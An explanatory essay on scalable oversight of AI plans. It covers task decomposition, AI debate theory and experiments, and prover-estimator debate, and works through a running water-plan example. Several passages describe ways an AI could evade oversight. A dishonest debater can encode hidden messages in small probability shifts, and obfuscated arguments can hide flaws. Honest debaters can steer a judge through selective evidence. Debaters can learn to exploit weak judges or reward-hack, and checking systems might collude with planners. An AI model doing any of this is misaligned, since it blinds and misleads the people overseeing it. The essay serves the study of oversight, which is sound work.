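Every extra level in a tree adds another chance for error. EleutherAI, a research group, had the language model GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, either directly or one step at a time. Splitting the problem into steps helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 17% with three. When the model answered directly, accuracy fell from 15% to less than 2%.

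*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied a similar method to whole novels. The models could take in only a few pages at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into pieces. The model summarised each piece, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by comparing alternative summaries, judging each one only against the text it directly summarised. Having people read whole books to judge the final summaries would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

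For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than any of the steps that produced them, because mistakes from every level accumulated in the final summary. An overseer who approves each step after checking it only against its inputs could therefore end up with a poor result.

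Some of the mistakes came from missing context. When someone asks the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* for her hand in a dance, the model, which had only a fragment of the chapter, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about details that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a theme, such as growing resentment. A water plan might have the same problem if ten annual reports each mention that the river is slightly lower than the year before, and the helper summarising each report leaves this out. The tree does let a sceptical reader trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the passage it came from.

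*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Ought on answering questions about scientific papers. A developer started with a crude split, such as finding the section that describes a trial's placebo and then asking what the placebo was. When the program made a mistake, the developer checked each step to see whether the program had found the wrong section or misread the right one, and improved only the step that had failed. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing placebos, from 53% to 70% on whether participants had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

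The developers always had the correct answers, so they could tell when the program was wrong and look for the step responsible. Nobody has the correct answer for a ten-year plan, so a city could use this method to improve how a system reads contracts, but not how it combines findings about contracts, pumps and rainfall into a judgment of the plan.

The combining step matters a great deal. In work by Press and colleagues, cited by Reppert and colleagues, a language model that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Asking follow-up questions lowered this error rate.

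### Splitting questions for stronger models

These accuracy figures are out of date. Reppert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that complex tasks needed several calls to a model because models were weak. Current models can read a whole novel, or a contract with all its schedules, in a single call. The case for splitting tasks now depends less on helping the model find an answer and more on helping a weaker overseer follow it.

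The two aims had begun to diverge by 2023. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared several ways of getting a model to answer questions. The model was right 86.0% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning in one continuous passage, and 81.8% of the time when separate copies answered the subquestions. Using subquestions made the model less accurate but its stated reasoning more faithful, meaning that it gave a better account of what produced the answer. In earlier experiments with continuous reasoning, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes often left the model's answer unchanged. An overseer who reads such reasoning may be checking something that had little influence on the answer.

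More readable reasoning doesn't guarantee better judgments. Researchers have since tested simple forms of oversight on people who knew that a model was usually, but not always, right. They found no overall benefit, and people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. The same researchers reanalysed earlier, more encouraging data and concluded that human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. Overseers will probably lose that advantage as models improve.

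### Wentworth's case against factoring problems

Wentworth accepts that some problems split well (production lines are an obvious example), but he objects to relying on splitting as a general method. A general method has to split a hard question, then every subquestion that is still too hard, and so on. If people miss a crucial consideration when splitting even one of these, the final answer may be wrong. An engineer who agreed with him described projects where the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, or to realise that the customer's requirements were different from what everyone had thought. A helper who knew only about the laser would have found neither.

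This objection is weaker against checking one plan than against a method meant to handle every question. An overseer needs only this plan to split well, and can refuse to approve it if it doesn't. In the toy experiments, the program standing in for H answered "?" whenever the helpers' answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, and a human overseer could do the same. But that requires noticing a problem, and the four answers about plant A fit together, so H would have no reason to answer "?".

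Wentworth also expects persuasive errors to spread up the tree. Suppose a helper near the bottom ignores its question and instead argues that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something else. If the helper above is persuaded, it passes the argument up a level, whether or not the argument is true. If one in 10,000 bottom-level helpers wrote such a message, a tree with 59,049 bottom-level helpers would contain about six of these messages, and the most persuasive would be the most likely to reach the top. This could happen even if every helper were honestly doing its best.

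Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory, replied that Wentworth was relying on intuitions about human institutions, which may fail for a different reason. In economists' models of firms and markets, most inefficiency comes from people having different interests and largely disappears if everyone wants the same thing. Copies of one helper could all want the same thing. Christiano and colleagues had similarly written in 2018 that nobody would have to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences among copies of X.

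Wentworth answered that people with a shared goal still have to get information to one another. He had worked at startups where about 20 people seemed to want the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They saved most of that time by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection, since everyone could see from the price what a risk would cost the others. Wentworth added that people tend to reflexively hide evidence against their own answers, and that models trained to imitate people would do so too.

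Dai agreed that prices carry information, but he thought expensive coordination might not matter much when labour was practically free. He asked why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't be enough, though he was sceptical of the method himself, partly for other reasons. Wentworth thought bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow. He conceded to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, that if every helper is a copy of the same model, developers have to work out a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee.

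The experiments give Wentworth some support. The relay players had no obvious conflict of interest, and the book summaries all came from one model trained for one purpose, yet information still went missing. But the relay is weak evidence about how well copies could work together with practice, because the players had little time to develop a procedure. Dai's point about interests also does little to address persuasive errors, because an argument that fools one helper will probably fool an identical helper one level up.

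Measurements can prevent some of these errors. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about a society of helpers that could run experiments. In the water plan, a load test would settle a dispute about plant B's pumps no matter how persuasively the helpers argued.

### Plans from a much more capable system

Yudkowsky makes the more sweeping claim that people could never confirm a plan was safe just by examining it if the plan was powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Such a plan would work because the AI knew things people didn't, so people could not work out its consequences from their own knowledge. If they could work out all of them, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not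 see why cold air comes out, because the design depends on physical laws they don't know.

Christiano thinks evaluation can improve along with planning. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, he described a single model with two outputs: plans, and answers to people's questions about those plans. People use the answers to judge the plans. Both outputs draw on the same data and internal computation. Alfour asked how the evaluations could be reliable for plans more complex and dangerous than any in training. Christiano responded by asking why the model's ability to make such plans would carry over to new situations when its ability to evaluate them would not.

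Yudkowsky imagines an overseer who relies on human knowledge, while Christiano imagines one helped by a system that knows as much as the planner. In the air conditioner example, such a helper could explain that a gas warms when compressed and cools when it expands, and could suggest a small experiment to confirm each claim. This might take months, but the overseer would end up with good reasons to expect cold air. So the example shows that a correct design alone may not be enough for an overseer, but it doesn't show that an explanation and some tests would also fail.

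Christiano's approach depends on the helper revealing what it knows. He said his research focused on cases where the part of a model that plans has knowledge about a plan's consequences that the part that answers questions doesn't use. Yudkowsky also expects very capable systems to make deals with each other, so one checking a design might approve it in exchange for a share of the benefits. A plan may also depend on how millions of people will react to something new, which, unlike the behavior of gases, no small experiment could establish.

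Nobody has tested these views on a system far more capable than people, so the dispute remains open. Yudkowsky's claim matters little for the current water plan, because engineers and lawyers already understand pumps, mains and contracts. It would matter more if the AI recommended closing plant A because of a pattern in the data that no hydrologist could recognise or explain.

### When checking is easier than doing

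Amplification relies on the common belief that checking work is easier than producing it. In the comments on Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Jonathan Paulson argued that people regularly succeed in delegating work they couldn't do themselves, because it is often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it. Wentworth thought this was rarely the main reason delegation succeeds. He thought the person delegating could usually have done the work, or was buying something standardised enough for other experts to notice bad work.

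Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, gave examples of things that are hard to make but easy to check. Putting people on the moon was very difficult, but anyone could see the astronauts land and return. An mRNA vaccine is hard to design, but a conventional trial can show whether it works. By contrast, Louis XV was rich but could not have commissioned a smallpox vaccine, because his doctors had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked.

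In each of the successful cases, the buyer can see the result. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a customer-tracking app, and it turned out slow and full of bugs. Simon Fischer pointed out that noticing this doesn't require knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle would have needed to know how to code to pick a competent developer. A council voting on a ten-year plan has the same problem the uncle had when hiring, because it has to choose before it can see the result.

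If an overseer can't see the result, the difficulty of checking depends on what the plan claims. Someone who says a network contains a five-link route can point to the route, and anyone can follow it. To show that no route is shorter, they need evidence about all the other routes. Similarly, a load test can show that plant B produces 80 units a day, but no single test can show that nothing in the plan will leave the city short of water.

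An engineer who saw a drawing of the narrow main could refute that broader claim in an afternoon, but someone has to find the drawing first. A helper answering a neutral question about plant B has no particular reason to look for it, but an opponent in a debate does.

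## Debate: narrowing a dispute about a plan to one claim

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who wins, usually after checking only a small part of the argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. For the water plan, it would give one system a reason to look for the drawing of the narrow main.

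### How a debate runs

Both systems receive the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for finding whatever will defeat the other.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists every relevant factor, such as the quality of the beaches. Each debater has to respond to the previous statement, and the first would lose by switching from Alaska to Hawaii. The debate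 ends when one side no longer expects that saying more would change the judge's mind.

A complete answer would be a huge tree of every argument and reply, including replies to replies. The debate follows one path down this tree. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether an expert's move is good but can count the score at the end. If two strong players play the game out, the result is some evidence of whether the move was good.

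One path can stand in for the whole tree only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting. A problem with exact answers shows why it might be true. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose a debater claims there are 169, and the rules require it to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. Its two numbers must add up to 169, so at least one is false, and the opponent identifies a false one. The debater then has to divide that range in the same way. After ten rounds, the disputed range contains a single number. The judge only has to check the debater's addition and whether that number is prime, not count all the primes. An honest debater could give true numbers at every stage.

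### A debate about closing plant A

In a debate about a plan, a proposer splits its claim into parts, a critic picks the part it disputes, and the proposer splits that part in turn. They continue until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to check. Here is how that might go for the water plan:

| Claim in dispute | How the proposer splits it | Part the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Closing plant A is good for the city | There will be enough water; the new pipes are worth more than plant A; these points are enough | There will be enough water |
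| There will be enough water | Plant B will supply 80 units; the county will supply at least 20; the city will need at most 100; these points are enough | The county will supply at least 20 |
| The county will supply at least 20 | The contract obliges it to; it will have the water; these points are enough | The contract obliges it to |
| The contract obliges it to | The main text promises 50 units; nothing else in the contract lowers this below 20 | Nothing else lowers this below 20 |

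In this version, the critic produces the schedule that lets the county cut deliveries to zero in a drought. The judge reads one page and sees that the proposer's last claim is false. The critic wins because it has read the whole contract and found the exception, which a helper with only the main text would have missed.

The splits include the claim that the listed points are enough, so the critic can attack that too. If the critic had disputed that claim in the second row, it could have shown the judge the drawing of the narrow main or pointed to two steps that do harm only in combination.

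If every claim splits into two, an argument with 1,024 leaf claims takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one round. The judge still checks only one leaf, but it matters a lot that the critic chooses it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who checks a conference timetable by picking one of its *J* requirements at random. If the timetable has a conflict, the check finds it with a probability of at least 1/*J*. So a judge who picked one of 1,024 leaves at random might have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one, whereas a critic that knows which leaf is false can point the judge to it. If a capable critic has an incentive to win and disputes nothing, that is also some evidence for the leaves the judge didn't check.

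Winning this way shows that the proposer's argument contains a false claim, but the plan may still be good. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if one point is refuted, even if they made other good points, because otherwise a short debate couldn't represent a large tree. This rule suits arguments that need all their parts, so a proposer should claim only what the plan needs. For example, if the city mothballed plant A, any two of its three sources would be enough, so a proposer who claimed that all three would always deliver could lose a debate about a good plan.

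Other arguments combine several pieces of weak evidence. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge, and that the idea needs to be tested in experiments.

### What the theorems prove

Irving and colleagues also studied debate mathematically, with a computer program as the judge. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a single system can give it a proposed answer to check, it can solve the problems in NP, which include many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify.

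A proposal followed by one reply goes further. Write H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 if the judge accepts proposal *x* to question *q* after hearing reply *y*. The proposer can win if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

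The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies its test without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. One of their examples is a dispute over a long simulation. If two systems disagreed about what a computer model of the river would show after 3,650 daily steps, they could narrow the dispute to a single day in 12 rounds by repeatedly halving the disputed period. This procedure works only if the simulation involves no chance. It tests whether someone ran the model correctly, but even a correctly run model may not match how the real river behaves.

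In the original theory, an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents procedures in which the honest debater needs little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work than either debater. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

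In one version, the proposer writes out its entire computation, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method also uses cross-examination, in which each debater questions separate copies of its opponent that can't communicate with one another. A debater that lies must then keep its story consistent across copies that don't know what the others have been asked. Both techniques work only for arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time.

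Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little the judge has to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits of the debate and the original input that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. They represent a computation as a circuit of logic gates, where each gate combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the value at every gate, and the critic names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs log₂(*s*) bits to read which gate the critic named, one bit for the value at that gate and two for its inputs:

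bits inspected ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

For a circuit of about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. The judge can't do much better, because answering any question that depends on all *n* bits of the input requires inspecting at least log₂(*n*) bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random reduces the number by at most a few. The 2026 theorems again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is an open question whether debates between real language models would need so little inspection.

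The number is so small partly because everyone agrees beforehand on what each gate does, so the judge can look up whether a step is correct. A water plan has no such circuit, so someone has to judge whether "pumps, river and mains" covers everything that plant B's deliveries depend on, and may need to read several documents to do so. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a debate can reach the disputed step quickly, but not that the step will be easy to judge.

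### The oracle that stands for human judgment

The 2023 paper represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question. The oracle can also represent other outside information, such as a search result or a sensor reading. During training, the debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge asks real people. The number of questions people answer doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

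People disagree, so the oracle's answers can be random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an AI reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. It proposes to leave out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If the critic objects, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

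Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the final answer may be to errors in the oracle's probabilities, using a number *K* that is larger for more sensitive arguments. The number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it grows with *K*² and can be very large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published procedure gives about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, though a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

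Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider one case especially important for safety, in which an AI proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired effect. If people could verify the argument through very extensive reflection, a debate lets them verify it by judging a fixed number of steps. That condition is reasonable for many claims about the water plan. Given enough time, a group of lawyers could probably work out what the contract requires. But people can't determine by reflection alone whether a severe drought will occur in the next ten years.

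The oracle would return an answer anyway. If 30% of raters expect a severe drought, the correct report under the procedure is 0.30, because that is how often the oracle answers yes. A proposer with excellent evidence that the true chance is 60% would lose if it reported that figure and the critic objected. Zhang and colleagues point out that in formal work on debate, human judgments define what is correct, and they say the same of newer procedures with only one AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-system procedures for computations that consult an oracle. Removing the critic may take fewer resources, but the result would still reflect the raters' opinions rather than the true chance of drought.

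Irving and colleagues similarly argue that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the result. The drought forecast has the same problem. The debaters can still argue about the river records and the quality of a hydrologist's model, but the forecast itself needs different treatment.

A debater can also say that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and then successfully defends that claim. A critic might win the water debate by showing that the evidence doesn't support the proposer's confidence about the river. This would be useful, although the council would still have to vote. But if judges accept claims of ignorance too easily, debaters will learn to make them about everything.

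### Experiments with human and AI judges

The theorems leave open whether real judges reach better answers after watching a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people and eight language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

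Some judges took part in a consultancy instead. In this baseline, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one, while the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced it. A council is usually in a similar position to the judge when it has hired one consultant, or asked one AI, to present a plan.

| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
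|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All the changes were statistically significant except those for people in a consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 in a debate. The researchers did not instruct the models in this table to hold any belief while judging.

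Debate clearly made people's answers more accurate, but it didn't make individuals reliable. They started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it, at 57.6%. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, which would score at least that high by guessing about one time in eleven. They also started from a lower level than the consultancy group, so comparing the two gains probably makes debate look somewhat better than it is.

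In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, because a single judge might believe whatever fitted their existing views. Combining judges helped in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. A vote weighted by each person's stated confidence did best, while having people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A council could reasonably ask several people to judge a debate separately and treat a close vote or low confidence as a reason to investigate further.

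The results for models are a reason not to replace these people with a cheap AI judge. Carro and colleagues think the stronger models had already learned many of the facts in training, so debate could add less. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. Some other models given the same kind of instruction improved, so the effect depends on the judge. The instruction may also have been confusing, since it told the models both to keep to a perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough.

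In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate using a small neural network as the judge of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only six pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels the debaters chose. When the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit, accuracy was 74.4%. This suggests that a planner should have to commit to its main claim before the critic attacks it.

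Later experiments used text instead of pixels. Carro and colleagues report that in 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters quote from a passage that the judge couldn't read, and debate did better than consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges answer questions about passages they couldn't read, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

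Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the human judges' mistakes in the 2023 consultancies to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent can prevent this by quoting what the adviser left out. That advantage may be smaller when the judge can already see all the evidence and only needs help with the reasoning.

Developers have also begun to use debate for its original purpose, training models. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score) compared with standard training on AI feedback. In another 2026 experiment, training with a weaker judge made a model better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

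None of these tasks was much like judging a long-horizon plan. Each had a correct answer that the experimenters knew, and none required the judge to predict what would happen if someone acted on a proposal. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were difficult because the facts were unfamiliar, not because they required many steps of reasoning or a long horizon. The experiments with hidden passages come closest to one part of the job, since their judges were in much the same position as a councillor who has no time to read a 300-page contract. The results suggest that two debaters quoting from the contract would be more useful to the councillor than one adviser. The results provide much less evidence about the drought, or about whether all the pieces together make a good plan.

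### Honest debaters can still steer the judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with other beliefs that nobody has tested. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, when it is in fact unsafe. The proposer can win honestly with any of several sets of accurate evidence. To lead the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage, it can choose the evidence that points that way. The critic can't win by objecting, because the debate isn't about maintenance.

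Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2023 procedure with a random oracle. At each step, the proposer reports a probability, and the critic compares it with its own estimate. Neither estimate is perfect, so the procedure has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest proposer can use this tolerance to send a hidden message. It makes every report slightly too high if the answer to some unrelated question is yes, and slightly too low if the answer is no. If the shifts are small enough, they change the proposer's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points.

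The amount the debate reveals about the unrelated question grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, up to a limit, where Δ is the size of each shift and *T* is the number of rounds. With *K* = 1, the theorem guarantees that the shifts hardly matter only if they are below 1/2,400. At that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about six million rounds. The message might get through sooner, since this is a lower bound with an unspecified constant, but the theorem gives little reason to worry about tiny numerical shifts in a debate of ten rounds.

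Choosing among true statements could be more of a problem. Holland and colleagues describe searching a list with three quarters of the correct answers in one half. A system that picks a correct answer at random has done what it was asked, but anyone who sees the answer can guess which half holds most of the correct ones and be right 75% of the time. A debater using ordinary language has far more freedom than this to choose what to mention, how to frame it and in what order.

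They also propose a partial remedy for the numerical shifts. The critic can challenge the proposer's average error over the last *W* rounds as well as its error in a single round, which exposes shifts of about 1/(*d*√*W*), where *d* is roughly 150*K*. In their theorem, an honest proposer on the right side still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that keeps making shifts of that size wins less than 1% of the time. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. The remedy doesn't address a proposer that makes only accurate statements but selects them carefully.

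This matters most when an overseer has to choose between two acceptable strategies. Suppose the city would have enough water whether it closed plant A or kept it and raised water charges to pay for new pipes. A proposer could honestly win a debate about whether closing A leaves enough water while citing true stories about A's breakdowns. The council might then conclude that A is badly run and close it for that reason, although plant B may have broken down just as often.

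The council would do better to debate the comparison directly, with one system arguing for closure and the other for higher charges. The second system would then gain by bringing up B's breakdowns. If councillors notice that their choice depends on A being badly run, they can also hold a separate debate on that. These precautions are weaker if both debaters are copies of one model that prefers closure, because each might leave out the same facts. A zero-sum debate gives them no reason to mention a fact that wouldn't change who wins.

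Holland and colleagues measure what a judge could infer from a debate, which may be more than a real judge notices or believes. Their critic can also estimate every step about as accurately as the proposer. In a long argument built to mislead, a critic may be sure that something is wrong but unable to find it.

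## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

The critic in the water debate won because it had found the drought schedule. If it had known that the plan would fail but not which of the proposer's claims was wrong, it could only have guessed, which is no better than having the judge check a leaf claim at random. An obfuscated argument is a long argument known to contain an error that neither debater can locate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, credit Beth Barnes with pointing out the problem in 2020. The original theory of debate did not account for it because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false leaf.

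*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the critic can't tell which without factoring the number. Whichever range the critic disputes, the dishonest debater divides it again, and the judge ends up checking a few numbers that almost certainly aren't factors.

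A similar trick works outside arithmetic. Suppose the plan would leave the city short of water whether or not the county drills new wells. The proposer claims that the county will drill the wells next year, and that if it does, the city will have enough water. If the county drills, the second claim is false, and if it doesn't, the first one is. A critic that can't predict what the county will do won't know which claim to dispute, even if it is certain that the city will run short.

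Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so a debater doesn't need a contrived puzzle to produce one.

### A hundred reasonable steps

Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being true, and each is 99% likely. The conclusion is then only 37% likely, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Yet an engineer who examines any one step will rightly say that it is almost certainly true, and a judge who never makes mistakes and checks ten steps at random will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time.

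By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that are each 99.99% likely has a conclusion that is 99% likely. The two arguments will usually look the same to the judge, because every step checked in either one is correct. A critic can also object to both that there is probably a mistake somewhere. If the judge accepts this objection, no long argument can win, and if the judge rejects it, bad long arguments will win too.

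Plans built from many soft judgements are especially likely to contain flaws that nobody can locate. A critic can prove that a step in a calculation is wrong, but an estimate that plant B's repair costs will rise by 2% a year can be slightly optimistic without being demonstrably false. If the forecast savings are the product of ten estimates and each is 3% too high, the savings are 34% too high, yet a critic would struggle to win a debate over any one of the errors.

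The critic's best evidence may also not concern any particular step. The critic may have studied hundreds of plant closures and learned that cities like this one usually regret them. The judge in the water debate would then have to weigh that hunch against a hundred reasonable claims. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) concede that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and that research plans may be hard to defend step by step.

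If training penalises only the errors that critics can find, it will tend to leave the others in place, whether or not the planner intends this.

### Paying a critic to admit uncertainty

Having the proposer write out its whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate, would avoid obfuscation, but a complete argument for a ten-year plan could be enormous. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a procedure that keeps the short path and doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The proposer becomes a prover. The critic becomes an estimator, which says how likely each claim is to be true. It works like this:

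1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability for it. The prover receives an initial payment, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the claim above. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the estimator pays the prover. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays the estimator.
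4. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and they repeat the process for that subclaim.
5. At the last level, a person judges one leaf claim. The debaters settle up according to how far the estimator's probability was from that judgment.

The average payment to the prover in each round is

stake × direction × (new probability − old probability)

where the direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". At the last level, the human judgment replaces the new probability, counting as 1 for true and 0 for false. The stakes rise from round to round, so being caught late costs the estimator more than it gained by lying early.

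Suppose the prover correctly says that at least two of the city's three water sources are working today. In fact all three are working, and the judge can check any one of them. With suitable stakes (4/9 for the initial payment, then 2/3 and 1), the prover's average payments are:

| Stage | Honest estimator | Estimator that keeps lying | Estimator that changes its story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the main claim | 100%, pays 0.44 | 40%, pays 0.18 | 40%, pays 0.18 |
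| Probability for each source | 100%, pays 0 | 60%, pays 0 | 100%, pays 0.40 |
| Judge checks one source | Pays 0 | Pays 0.40 | Pays 0 |
| Total paid to the prover | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The estimator does best by telling the truth from the start. If it keeps lying, its 60% figures are consistent with its 40%, but the judge then finds that the source is working. If it changes its answer, the inconsistency counts against it.

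Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can defeat the argument without finding the error by giving the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%. These probabilities are consistent if exactly one step is false. If the prover claims that 99% is too low for some step, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing.

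### How much an argument may depend on its parts

An estimator could give the same answers about a sound argument with 100 steps, all of them true. The prover could then show only that the estimator was wrong by one percentage point about one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't greatly change the verdict.

Write *z* for the correct answers to the subclaims and V(*z*) for the verdict they support. Suppose someone replaces them with uncertain answers *z*′, each of which is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way the errors might be related,

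P[V(*z*′) ≠ V(*z*)] ≤ ρε

A small ρ means a robust argument. The smallest possible values for some simple cases are:

| What the verdict depends on | ρ |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no claim | 1 |
| At least two of three sources working, when all three are | 1.5 |
| A majority of 90 studies, when 60 are favourable | 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies, when 50 are favourable | 50 |
| All of 100 steps being true | 100 |

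In the third case, the majority changes only if at least 15 of the 60 favourable studies (a quarter) are wrong. An error rate of 1/4 could therefore overturn the verdict every time, which gives ρ = 4. In the last case, the definition gives the same limit as adding up each step's chance of failure.

Sixty studies that use the same rainfall record could all be wrong together, so adding studies doesn't always add certainty. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, whose author doesn't work on debate, raised a similar objection to the 2025 version of the theory, which built stable arguments from evidence it assumed to be independent. The 2026 version no longer uses that construction, and its definition of stability allows for any relationship between errors. But if each study has a 10% chance of being wrong, ρ = 4 guarantees only that the majority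 verdict is right at least 60% of the time.

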